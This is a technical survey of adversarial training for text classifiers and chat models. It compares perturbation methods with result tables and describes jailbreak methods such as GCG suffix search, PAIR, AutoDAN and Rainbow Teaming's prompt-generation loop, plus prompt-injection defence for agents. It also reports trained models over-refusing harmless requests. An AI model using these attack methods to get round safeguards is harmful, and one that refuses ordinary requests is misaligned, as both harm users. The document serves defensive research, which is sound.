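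OpenAI trains updated agents against the strongest version of this attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. One round had already produced a new model for all Atlas users. The company also adds techniques it observes in real attacks to the loop, and uses the attacks to improve safeguards outside the model. It gives no success rates from before or after a round, so the benefit of each round is unknown. It says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, which implies that the rounds would have to continue indefinitely.

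### Choosing a schedule by budget

A trainer can decide when to generate the examples based on how much longer the run may take than ordinary fine-tuning. The multiples below come from Ivgi and Berant's results on IMDB and BoolQ and will vary with text length and search speed.

- For two to four times as long, use an embedding-space method such as FreeLB and compute the perturbations during training. Check the result on the task at hand, because FreeLB helped much less on BoolQ than on IMDB.
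- For about 4 to 13 times, add four to twelve random rewordings of each text, and stop adding them when robustness stops rising. For short texts there is little reason to spend more.
- For about 30 to 60 times, run a fast greedy search such as TextFooler during training.
- For 200 times or more, run best-first search during training.

Offline search is worth considering when the trainer cannot attack the model during training, as with fine-tuning through a vendor's service, or when several models will share the examples. Those examples should come from an earlier online run if possible. For a chat model that will stay in use, generating examples in rounds is the practical choice, with enough of the budget reserved for new attacks on each new version.

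## Deciding where to perturb, and whether matching the attack helps

People who attack a deployed text model can change its input text but can't directly change the embeddings. Altinisik and colleagues give this as their reason for expecting input-space perturbation to protect best, since only a defence that operates on text can train on the perturbations an attack produces. Following this matching argument requires a search over words during training, which takes much more compute than gradient steps on the embeddings.

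### When training against one set protects against another

The argument has a sound core. Let $S_{\text{att}}(x)$ contain every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may use, and let $S_{\text{tr}}(x)$ contain every version that the training search may return. If $S_{\text{tr}}(x)$ contains all of $S_{\text{att}}(x)$, then

$$\max_{x'\in S_{\text{att}}(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S_{\text{tr}}(x)} L(\theta,x',y)$$

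because the maximum on the right covers every text on the left and possibly more. The attack cannot cause a higher loss than the worst loss in the training set of perturbations. The same holds for the averages over all inputs.

A low average worst loss also limits the error rate under attack. A classifier makes an error only when it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the average worst loss is $\bar{W}$, the classifier makes errors on at most a fraction $\bar{W}/\ln 2$ of the attacked inputs. An average worst loss of 0.07 would limit the error rate to about 10%.

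This derivation does not require training and attack to use the same space. An embedding-space method satisfies the condition if the region it searches includes the embeddings of every text the attacker could write. A word-swapping method fails the condition if the attacker can use substitutes that training excluded, as happens when TextFooler attacks a model trained with A2T.

Containment alone doesn't make a trained model safe, because the training search may miss the worst text. The inequality also applies to one input at a time, and training lowers the loss only on the training texts, so the worst loss on a new review may be much higher. Finally, $y$ is the label of the original text, so if an alteration has changed the correct answer, a low loss means the model has learned to give the wrong one.

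The worst loss can only rise as the set of perturbations used in training grows. Once the set includes words that reverse a review's meaning, no good classifier can keep that loss low.

### Whether a small ball contains another word

Altinisik and colleagues limited their embedding perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.003. For the inequality to cover even a single word swap, the new word's embedding would have to lie within that distance of the original word's.

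*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in BERT-tiny, a much smaller BERT with 128 numbers per embedding, the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was at least 0.030, with a median of 0.106. These figures measure the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the L2 distances are at least as large. Even the closest two tokens were therefore at least ten times the radius of 0.003 apart.

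Distances in the full-size model support the same conclusion. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) measured Euclidean distances between BERT's 768-dimensional token embeddings, which averaged just under 2. Neither source measured the exact model that Altinisik and colleagues used, but this average is hundreds of times larger than 0.003, so a ball of that radius almost certainly contains no word except the original.

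Attacks usually replace several words, which requires an even larger radius. If an attack replaces $k$ words and each substitute is at distance $d$ from the original, the whole text moves by $\sqrt{k}\,d$. For 13 replacements, the radius would have to be about 0.38 if $d=0.106$ and about 7 if $d=2$. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used radii of 0.15 to 0.6 for FreeLB, and Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept that range for their FreeLB baseline in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. Those radii might be large enough to cover swaps between very close neighbours, but they are hardly large enough to cover a typical attack.

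Embedding-space training can still help when the perturbation ball doesn't contain the attack, since the flatter loss around each word may extend some way beyond the ball. But protection is then not guaranteed, and its reach can only be determined by experiment.

### Seven defences against four attacks

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of single sentences from MR and full reviews from IMDB. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with seven defences. They used the published settings for the data augmentation and input-space methods, and three PGD steps for the two embedding-space methods. They then attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and the particle swarm attack PSO, all of which replace words.

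The table gives attack success rates (%), with MR before the slash and IMDB after it. The first two defences use data augmentation, the next three use input-space perturbation, and the last two use embedding-space perturbation.

| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 / 80.6 | 33.8 / 59.5 | 52.1 / 68.8 | 79.8 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 63.8 |
| SSMBA | 79.8 / 81.3 | 34.2 / 59.2 | 49.2 / 61.5 | 78.1 / 41.8 | 60.3 / 61.0 |
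| Back-translation | 72.8 / 45.9 | 30.4 / 36.4 | 47.1 / 41.4 | 75.6 / 42.8 | 56.5 / 41.6 |
| A2T | 77.9 / 86.5 | 27.6 / 51.1 | 44.1 / 65.0 | 75.0 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 59.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 79.7 / 65.3 | 30.8 / 43.7 | 45.5 / 52.5 | 72.7 / 35.4 | 57.2 / 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.3 / 72.8 | 26.5 / 49.4 | 44.0 / 57.9 | 74.7 / 30.2 | 56.1 / 52.6 |
| LDS | 88.6 / 91.5 | 22.3 / 56.9 | 55.3 / 66.5 | 79.8 / 70.8 | 61.5 / 71.4 |
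| PGD-AT | 87.8 / 94.7 | 20.9 / 43.0 | 52.9 / 61.0 | 80.7 / 66.2 | 60.5 / 66.2 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that input-space training is more robust than both non-adversarial augmentation and embedding-space training. On average, it beat SSMBA and both embedding-space methods on each dataset. But its lead over back-translation on MR was only 0.4 points, too small to mean much when the table doesn't report the spread between training runs. On IMDB, back-translation won easily, averaging 41.6% against 49.2% for the best input-space method.

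Back-translation matches none of the four attacks, since it rewrites whole sentences instead of swapping words. Altinisik and colleagues attribute its success on IMDB to the length of the reviews, which makes it easier to generate good and varied paraphrases. That explanation may be right, but it does not depend on matching the attack.

The A2T column is the most direct test of whether matching the attack helps, because one of the defences trained on that same attack. A2T training lowered the attack's success rate from 33.8% to 27.6% on MR and from 59.5% to 51.1% on IMDB. But PGD-AT, which doesn't change any words, lowered it further, to 20.9% and 43.0%. Of the seven defences, A2T training ranked fourth on MR and fifth on IMDB.

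A2T training helped much more against the A2T attack in Yoo and Qi's experiments, where it cut the attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. It also made TextFooler less successful on IMDB, whereas in the table above it made TextFooler more successful. The table's weak result for matching may therefore reflect that training run more than A2T itself.

PGD-AT's uneven results are consistent with its small perturbation radius. A flatter loss close to each word should hinder A2T, which makes only a few close substitutions. TextFooler allows more distant substitutions and normally doesn't limit their number, so it can move outside the region where the loss is flatter.

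### What each choice costs

The same experiment measured accuracy on unaltered text and how long four epochs of fine-tuning took. The Yelp columns show how well a model classified business reviews after being trained on film reviews.

| Training | MR accuracy (%) | MR model on Yelp (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) | IMDB model on Yelp (%) | Minutes, MR | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 38.2 | 79.0 |
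| SSMBA | 85.2 | 87.7 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 46.4 | 112.8 |
| Back-translation | 85.0 | 87.8 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 66.0 | 210.5 |
| A2T | 83.6 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 448.5 | 1,600.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 83.9 | 81.8 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 504.7 | 1,494.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.6 | 80.4 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 461.5 | 1,495.2 |
| LDS | 86.5 | 81.8 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 64.2 | 163.4 |
| PGD-AT | 86.6 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 69.0 | 158.2 |

Searching over words took 12 to 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on MR and 19 to 20 times as long on IMDB. A2T needed about six seconds to make one adversarial example. The embedding-space methods roughly doubled the training time. Back-translation took longer than either embedding-space method on IMDB, so data augmentation can be slower than embedding-space perturbation when it enlarges a dataset of long texts.

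The input-space methods lost up to 1.7 points of accuracy on the kind of text they trained on. They lost more on unfamiliar text, with the three MR models scoring 3.4 to 6.7 points below ordinary BERT on Yelp. PGD-AT was the only one of the seven defences that improved all four accuracy figures, so it is the natural choice for a team that cares mainly about clean accuracy.

### A benchmark that favours embedding perturbation

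Li and colleagues reached a very different ranking. They tested ten existing defences and FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB, on IMDB and AG News, a set of short news items that the model sorts by topic. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, the last of which can alter single characters as well as whole words.

They also put the same limits on every attack. An altered text had to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, and each word had at most 50 candidate substitutes. The attack could replace up to 30% of the words on AG News, where texts average 44 words, and up to 10% on IMDB, where they average 208. It could query the model at most 50 times per word of the text.

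The table gives accuracy (%) for a selection of the defences, with AG News before the slash and IMDB after it.

| Training | Unaltered text | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 / 92.1 | 19.1 / 10.3 | 23.5 / 5.3 | 27.2 / 5.8 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 94.4 / 91.9 | 38.6 / 19.0 | 43.3 / 16.1 | 42.9 / 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 / 93.2 | 24.8 / 26.0 | 26.7 / 18.9 | 39.4 / 21.0 |
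| FreeLB | 94.7 / 93.0 | 31.6 / 29.4 | 32.9 / 22.9 | 43.9 / 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 91.5 | 31.8 / 39.5 | 41.2 / 40.0 | 39.3 / 38.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 93.2 | 51.5 / 45.3 | 55.9 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.9 |

SAFER falls outside the three families. It classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym swaps, and combines the predictions.

Under TextFooler on IMDB, FreeLB++ kept 45.3% accuracy, while adversarial augmentation kept 19.0%. FreeLB++ used no altered texts in training, whereas augmentation used the output of an attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, FreeLB++ scored slightly lower than augmentation and the original FreeLB.

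Text length seems to affect which method works better. Augmentation beat PGD and FreeLB on the short AG News items under TextFooler and TextBugger, but it lost to both on the longer IMDB reviews under every attack. A fixed number of altered copies covers a much smaller share of the possible rewordings of a long review, whereas a gradient step changes every word's embedding at once.

### The effect of the radius

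FreeLB++ differs from FreeLB in two linked ways. It omits the projection that returns the perturbation to a ball, and it takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Without the projection, the number of steps $t$ and the step size $\alpha$ limit the perturbation instead:

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\lVert\delta_0\rVert+t\alpha$$

Li and colleagues trained PGD and the original FreeLB with different limits on the perturbation radius to isolate its effect. The results, shown in the table as accuracy (%), match their AG News figures.

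| Radius limit | PGD, unaltered | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, unaltered | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler without reducing clean accuracy. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler also rose steadily as the limit increased, but its accuracy under BERT-Attack did not improve. The results for a limit of 1 and for no limit are identical because the steps were too short for the perturbations to reach a limit of 1.

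The gains are hard to explain by the perturbation region containing the attacks. An attack on an AG News item may replace about 13 words. A perturbation with a total length of at most 1 could reproduce such an attack only if each substitute lay within $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.28, of the original word. Some close neighbours may be that near, but the average distances in full-size BERT suggest that most substitutes are farther away. More likely, a wider search flattens the loss over a larger area around each word.

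Li and colleagues also give 0.01 as their usual small radius, citing FreeLB, although Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used much larger values. The benchmark's FreeLB score of 31.6% under TextFooler is close to the 30.5% at a radius of 0.01, so part of FreeLB++'s advantage may come from comparing it with a version of FreeLB that used an unusually small radius.

Clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without projection, and then fell. Tuning the number of steps on clean accuracy alone would therefore set it too low for the best accuracy under attack.

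The extra steps also remove much of the usual saving in computation. Training with 30 steps takes roughly 30 times as much computation per batch as ordinary fine-tuning, and training with 10 steps roughly 10 times as much. That is similar to the overhead of the word searches that Altinisik and colleagues timed.

### Giving the defender the attacker's synonyms

A separate test by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of matching. Some defences need a list of synonyms. In the main benchmark, the defenders took theirs from GloVe and the attackers used counter-fitted vectors, so the lists only partly overlapped. In the separate test, the researchers gave three defences the attacker's list and kept everything else the same.

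The table gives the change in accuracy (%) from separate lists to a shared list. The figures again match the AG News results.

| Defence | Unaltered text | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 → 93.8 | 31.8 → 46.6 | 41.2 → 55.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 → 93.4 | 28.7 → 44.9 | 28.2 → 42.2 |
| ASCC | 92.3 → 91.4 | 28.2 → 39.0 | 37.0 → 44.2 |

When the defender knew the list of words the attacker would use, accuracy under attack rose by 7 to 16 points, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than one point.

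Yet DNE and ASCC perturb embeddings. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), which introduced DNE, replaces a word's embedding with a weighted mixture of its synonyms' embeddings:

$$\hat{e}=\sum_j\beta_j\,e(w_j),\qquad \beta_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\beta_j=1$$

Here $e(w_j)$ is the embedding of the synonym $w_j$. All such mixtures form the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region without dents that includes them all. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives the corresponding synonym, so the region always contains every swap on the list, while a ball around the original word may not. DNE extends the region to the synonyms of the synonyms.

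Mixing also helps because each training update moves the embeddings of all the synonyms with non-zero weights together. Training on one synonym at a time moves only that word's embedding and distorts its position relative to the others.

These results support the inequality but contradict the idea that only training on text can match an attack. Including the attacker's words in the region improved DNE and ASCC. Li and colleagues warn that a defender normally has no access to the attacker's list, so the figures for separate lists are more realistic. Even with the list, all three defences stayed below the 51.5% that FreeLB++ reached against TextFooler without using synonyms.

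### Why the two comparisons disagree

The results conflict most clearly for PGD on IMDB. PGD raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7% in Altinisik and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it from 88.8% to 72.3% in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

The radius explains part of the difference. PGD with a radius of 0.01 improved accuracy under TextFooler on AG News by less than three points, so a radius of 0.003 should help very little. But a perturbation that small should also do little harm, so the radius does not explain a 14-point rise in TextFooler's success rate. Differences between training runs might explain it, but neither comparison tests this.

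The limits on the attacks probably matter less than they seem to. Li and colleagues capped the share of replaced words, while Altinisik and colleagues mention no common cap. A model that resists changes to 10% of the words in a text may well fail when an attack can change more. But the capped attack fooled ordinary BERT on a larger share of IMDB reviews than Altinisik and colleagues' attack did, so it was not weak.

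The models may differ too. Altinisik and colleagues say they used only BERT-small because generating and testing so many examples took so much computation. They expect their comparison of the families to hold for larger models but did not test this.

Most importantly, the two comparisons cover different methods. Li and colleagues tested adversarial augmentation, which generates its examples before training, but no method that searches for word changes during training. Their results show that, on long texts, embedding perturbation can beat word swaps prepared in advance, but not whether it beats swaps found during training. Ivgi and Berant did search during training and reached 78.9% robust accuracy on IMDB, compared with 62.5% for FreeLB, but they did not test FreeLB++.

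Accuracy under attack can also be misleading. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, pushed a trained classifier's probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing its predictions. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. The weaknesses were still there, but the probabilities no longer showed which word swaps brought the attack closer to success. Neither comparison reports how confident its defended models were, so some of the differences between methods could come from this effect.

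### Newer comparisons

In the same work, Raina and colleagues also used ordinary adversarial training, training DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on film-review sentences altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that changes single characters. This raised accuracy under a fresh DeepWordBug attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, while training with PGD on embeddings raised it to 26.1%. Against three attacks that replace whole words, the same augmentation gained only three to six points, about as much as PGD, even though these attacks also change the input rather than the embeddings.

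*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests this kind of transfer more widely. It covers models that score text, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to write better ones. In most of the paper's attacks on reward models, the attacker has up to 512 rounds of edits to make a bad answer outscore a good one. In the sentence attack, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

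The table gives attack success rates (%) for reward models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, and the masked-model attack takes its replacements from a masked language model.

| Training | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
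| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

When one of the single methods trained on the same kind of change that the attack made, it defended better than the other single methods. Training on HotFlip cut HotFlip's success rate by 27 points but left masked-model swaps almost as successful as before, although both attacks replace tokens. Success rates were high partly because the attacker was allowed many edits. Some defences that barely lowered the rate still forced the attacker to make many more changes.

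The pattern had an exception among retrievers, models that find relevant passages for a search query. HotFlip eventually succeeded against all of them, but it needed an average of 20.3 steps against those trained on simple edits, 18.4 against those trained on HotFlip itself, and 16.2 against those trained ordinarily.

PGD protected the reward models less than training on simple edits or HotFlip did, but it used only one step, so these results do not show how well a longer search would work. Paraphrases helped even less, although back-translation worked well on IMDB. The methods also differed, because Tamber and colleagues trained the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores instead of adding the paraphrase as a new labelled example.

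A comparison from August 2026 found almost no difference between perturbing inputs and perturbing embeddings. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a small classifier to find and remove prompt injections before an AI agent reads them. A fixed model first turns each sentence and its context into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. One version of the training perturbed this embedding with a single gradient step. The other used paraphrases of the injections, which a language model wrote in advance without feedback from the classifier.

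In the test attack, which came from neither method, another language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using the outcome of every attempt against the defended agent. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed when not under attack, followed by the attack success rate (both in %), on a benchmark of banking, travel and messaging tasks. The weight is the share of the training loss that came from adversarial examples.

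| Weight | Perturbed numbers | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 1.9 | 24.6 / 0.0 |

At low weights, the two versions performed almost the same. At higher weights, paraphrase training stopped every attack but made the agent much less useful. Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbations can protect against real-text attacks without corresponding to any real text themselves.

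Their setting favoured that result. The perturbation changes a summary of a whole sentence rather than each word's embedding, so one step can represent a complete change of wording. The radius was also large, letting each number move by a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half of the list. We can infer little from the result about balls of radius 0.003 around single words.

### Choosing where to perturb

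Where to perturb depends mainly on how much the trainer knows about the attacker's changes. If the trainer knows the likely changes, such as misspellings meant to evade a filter, training should include them, with limits at least as loose as the attacker's, as long as the changes preserve the label. With a synonym list, the trainer can also take gradient steps inside a region like DNE's.

If the attacker's changes are unknown, embedding perturbation is a reasonable starting point because it isn't tied to a particular list of words. The trainer should then try several radii, starting near the typical distance between the model's own embeddings, and choose between them by running real text attacks. If the texts are long and the budget is limited, back-translation is also worth trying.

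Training can combine perturbations in input space and embedding space. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on simple edits, HotFlip, inserted sentences and PGD together, and it matched or beat each method used alone on three of the four attacks. To save time, they applied PGD and one randomly chosen kind of text change to each text.

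## Adapting the three families to chat models

A chat model writes its answer token by token instead of picking from a short list of labels as a classifier does. Its developer wants it to never give a harmful answer, no matter how a user words the request.

Attacks change accordingly. An attack on a chat model usually starts from a request the model would refuse and a harmful answer to it, and looks for a prompt that makes that answer likely. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

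$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_i p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The attacker also has more freedom than with film reviews, where edits must preserve the sentiment. The model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded, so the attacker can rewrite it completely or add gibberish as long as it stays harmful.

A chat model's answer has no label to be compared with, so another model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests and attacks, counts an attack as successful if the chat model fulfils the request or clearly tries to. A malicious program that doesn't run still counts.

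### The three-part loss

Mazeika and colleagues also proposed the loss that most later work uses in some form. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it, averaged over the training examples, as

$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x')}_{\text{away}}\;\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x')}_{\text{toward}}\;\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

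Here $x'$ is the altered request, $y_{\text{harm}}$ is the harmful answer the attack aims for and $y_{\text{safe}}$ is a refusal. The pair $(x_u,y_u)$ is an ordinary request with a good answer. The inner step searches the perturbation set for the altered request that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$x'=\arg\max_{z\in S(x)}\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid z)$$

The away term makes one harmful answer less likely, but a request has many harmful answers, and the model could switch to another wording. The toward term trains it to give a safe answer instead. A model that refuses everything would satisfy both terms, so the loss also needs the usefulness term.

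The away term has two versions. Mazeika and colleagues use $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer. This is 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so the term has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. The $\log p$ in the formula above has no lower bound. It is $-4.6$ at a probability of 1% and $-13.8$ at one in a million, so training can keep lowering it while the other terms get worse. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this happen, and their models stopped answering harmless requests. They fixed this by clamping the away term at $-5$. They still preferred $\log p$, because with the other version they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

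The usefulness term in the training objective had a weight of 1, and the other two terms had weights of 0.5 each. The training data contained seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

### Suffixes and paraphrases

A suffix attack appends a string of tokens to the request without changing the request itself. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the most relevant suffix attack here, improves the string step by step. Each step uses gradients to propose token replacements, runs the model on several hundred candidates and keeps the one that makes the harmful answer most likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about $10^{90}$ possible values.

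A paraphrase attack rewrites the request itself, for example as a scene in a story. In PAIR, an attacking language model revises its prompt based on the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

Embedding-space training shifts each token's embedding slightly and keeps the number of tokens the same, so it can't reproduce a suffix, which adds tokens, or a paraphrase, which replaces most of them. The guarantee that holds when the training set contains the attack therefore doesn't apply.

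### Fine-tuning on a stock of attack prompts

Data augmentation needs a large and varied stock of attack prompts before training starts. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, collect them in a grid. One side lists ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search improves them as follows:

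1. Take a prompt from the grid and choose a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style.
3. Discard the rewrite if it is too similar to the prompt it came from.
4. Run the target model on the rewrite.
5. Have a judging model compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep the prompt with the less safe answer.

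After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 judged 92% of the prompts in the grid successful. Without the similarity check in step 3, the figure was 99%, but the prompts were much more alike, which makes them worse training data despite the higher success rate.

Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,500 prompts by filling 15 grids and set aside 300 for testing. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat to write refusals to the other 1,200, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce those refusals with ordinary fine-tuning. This training uses only the toward term of the three-part loss.

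On the 300 test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The success rate of PAIR attacks on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 14% to 0%. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the new attacks succeeded 39% of the time. As with classifiers, the model looked far safer on stored examples than under a fresh attack, although a drop from 92% to 39% is substantial for fine-tuning on 1,200 examples.

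The model's usefulness barely changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 22.4% to 21.9%, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, went from 41.2% to 40.5%. Its helpfulness score, as rated by a reward model, fell by half a percentage point. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this drop to training only on attack prompts, and expect that adding ordinary requests would prevent it.

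The search takes much more compute than the fine-tuning. If each of the 15 grids took 2,000 rounds, the search took 30,000 rounds, each with several calls to a 70-billion-parameter model. A developer can reuse the prompts, though how well they transfer varies. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B worked 57% of the time on Llama 3 8B, while those found against Mistral 7B worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat.

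### Updating suffixes during training

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, is an input-space method that runs GCG inside the training loop. GCG needs about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to find one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is too slow to repeat for every batch. Mazeika and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 180 attack prompts and improve them a little at a time:

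1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the away and toward terms on these prompts, and the usefulness term on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the model and keep the improved prompts in the pool.
5. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

Each prompt comes up about once every 22 updates, so the five steps only have to adjust its suffix to what the model has learned since the last time. The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Finding 4,000 suffixes from scratch, eight for each update, would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

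Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. Every attack they tried succeeded less often than it did on Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, and they suggest training against several different attacks. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

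Despite that score, the R2D2 model had a serious fault, because it had partly learned to recognise a grammatical form instead of harm. When Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as the harmful training prompts, the model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions that it had refused as a command.

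Common benchmarks can miss refusals of ordinary requests because they leave out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Training ties refusals to those markers, so a model can score well on exam questions without the template and still refuse ordinary requests from users. Harmful training prompts should be phrased in many ways, and the harmless examples should include commands.

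### Continuous adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the embedding-space method of Xhonneux and colleagues, keeps the three-part loss and replaces the suffix search with gradient steps on the embeddings. Each step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta_t\big)\Big)$$

and the perturbation of each token may be no longer than $\varepsilon$. After ten steps, the model trains on the perturbed request. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that". For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\varepsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of a token's embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so most other words lie far outside the ball.

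To save memory, the researchers stored the model's parameters at 4-bit precision and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA.

One perturbation takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 suffix update. Over a whole run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 234,000 passes for CAT and 166 million for R2D2, a ratio of about 700. Their count assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight. With the *HarmBench* figures and the other assumptions unchanged, the same formula gives about 10.5 million passes for R2D2, or 45 times as many as CAT.

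Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant called CAPO, which replaces the three terms with one. It compares the model under attack with the original model $\theta_0$ without an attack:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}$$

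With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were in the original model. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds the target, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal, and CAPO therefore needs no ordinary examples.

The table gives results before and after training, all in per cent. The first three columns are attack success rates on 40 harmful requests.

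| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 38.3 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 37.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 69.4 → 67.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 | 69.4 → 67.2 |
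| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 54.3 → 50.7 |
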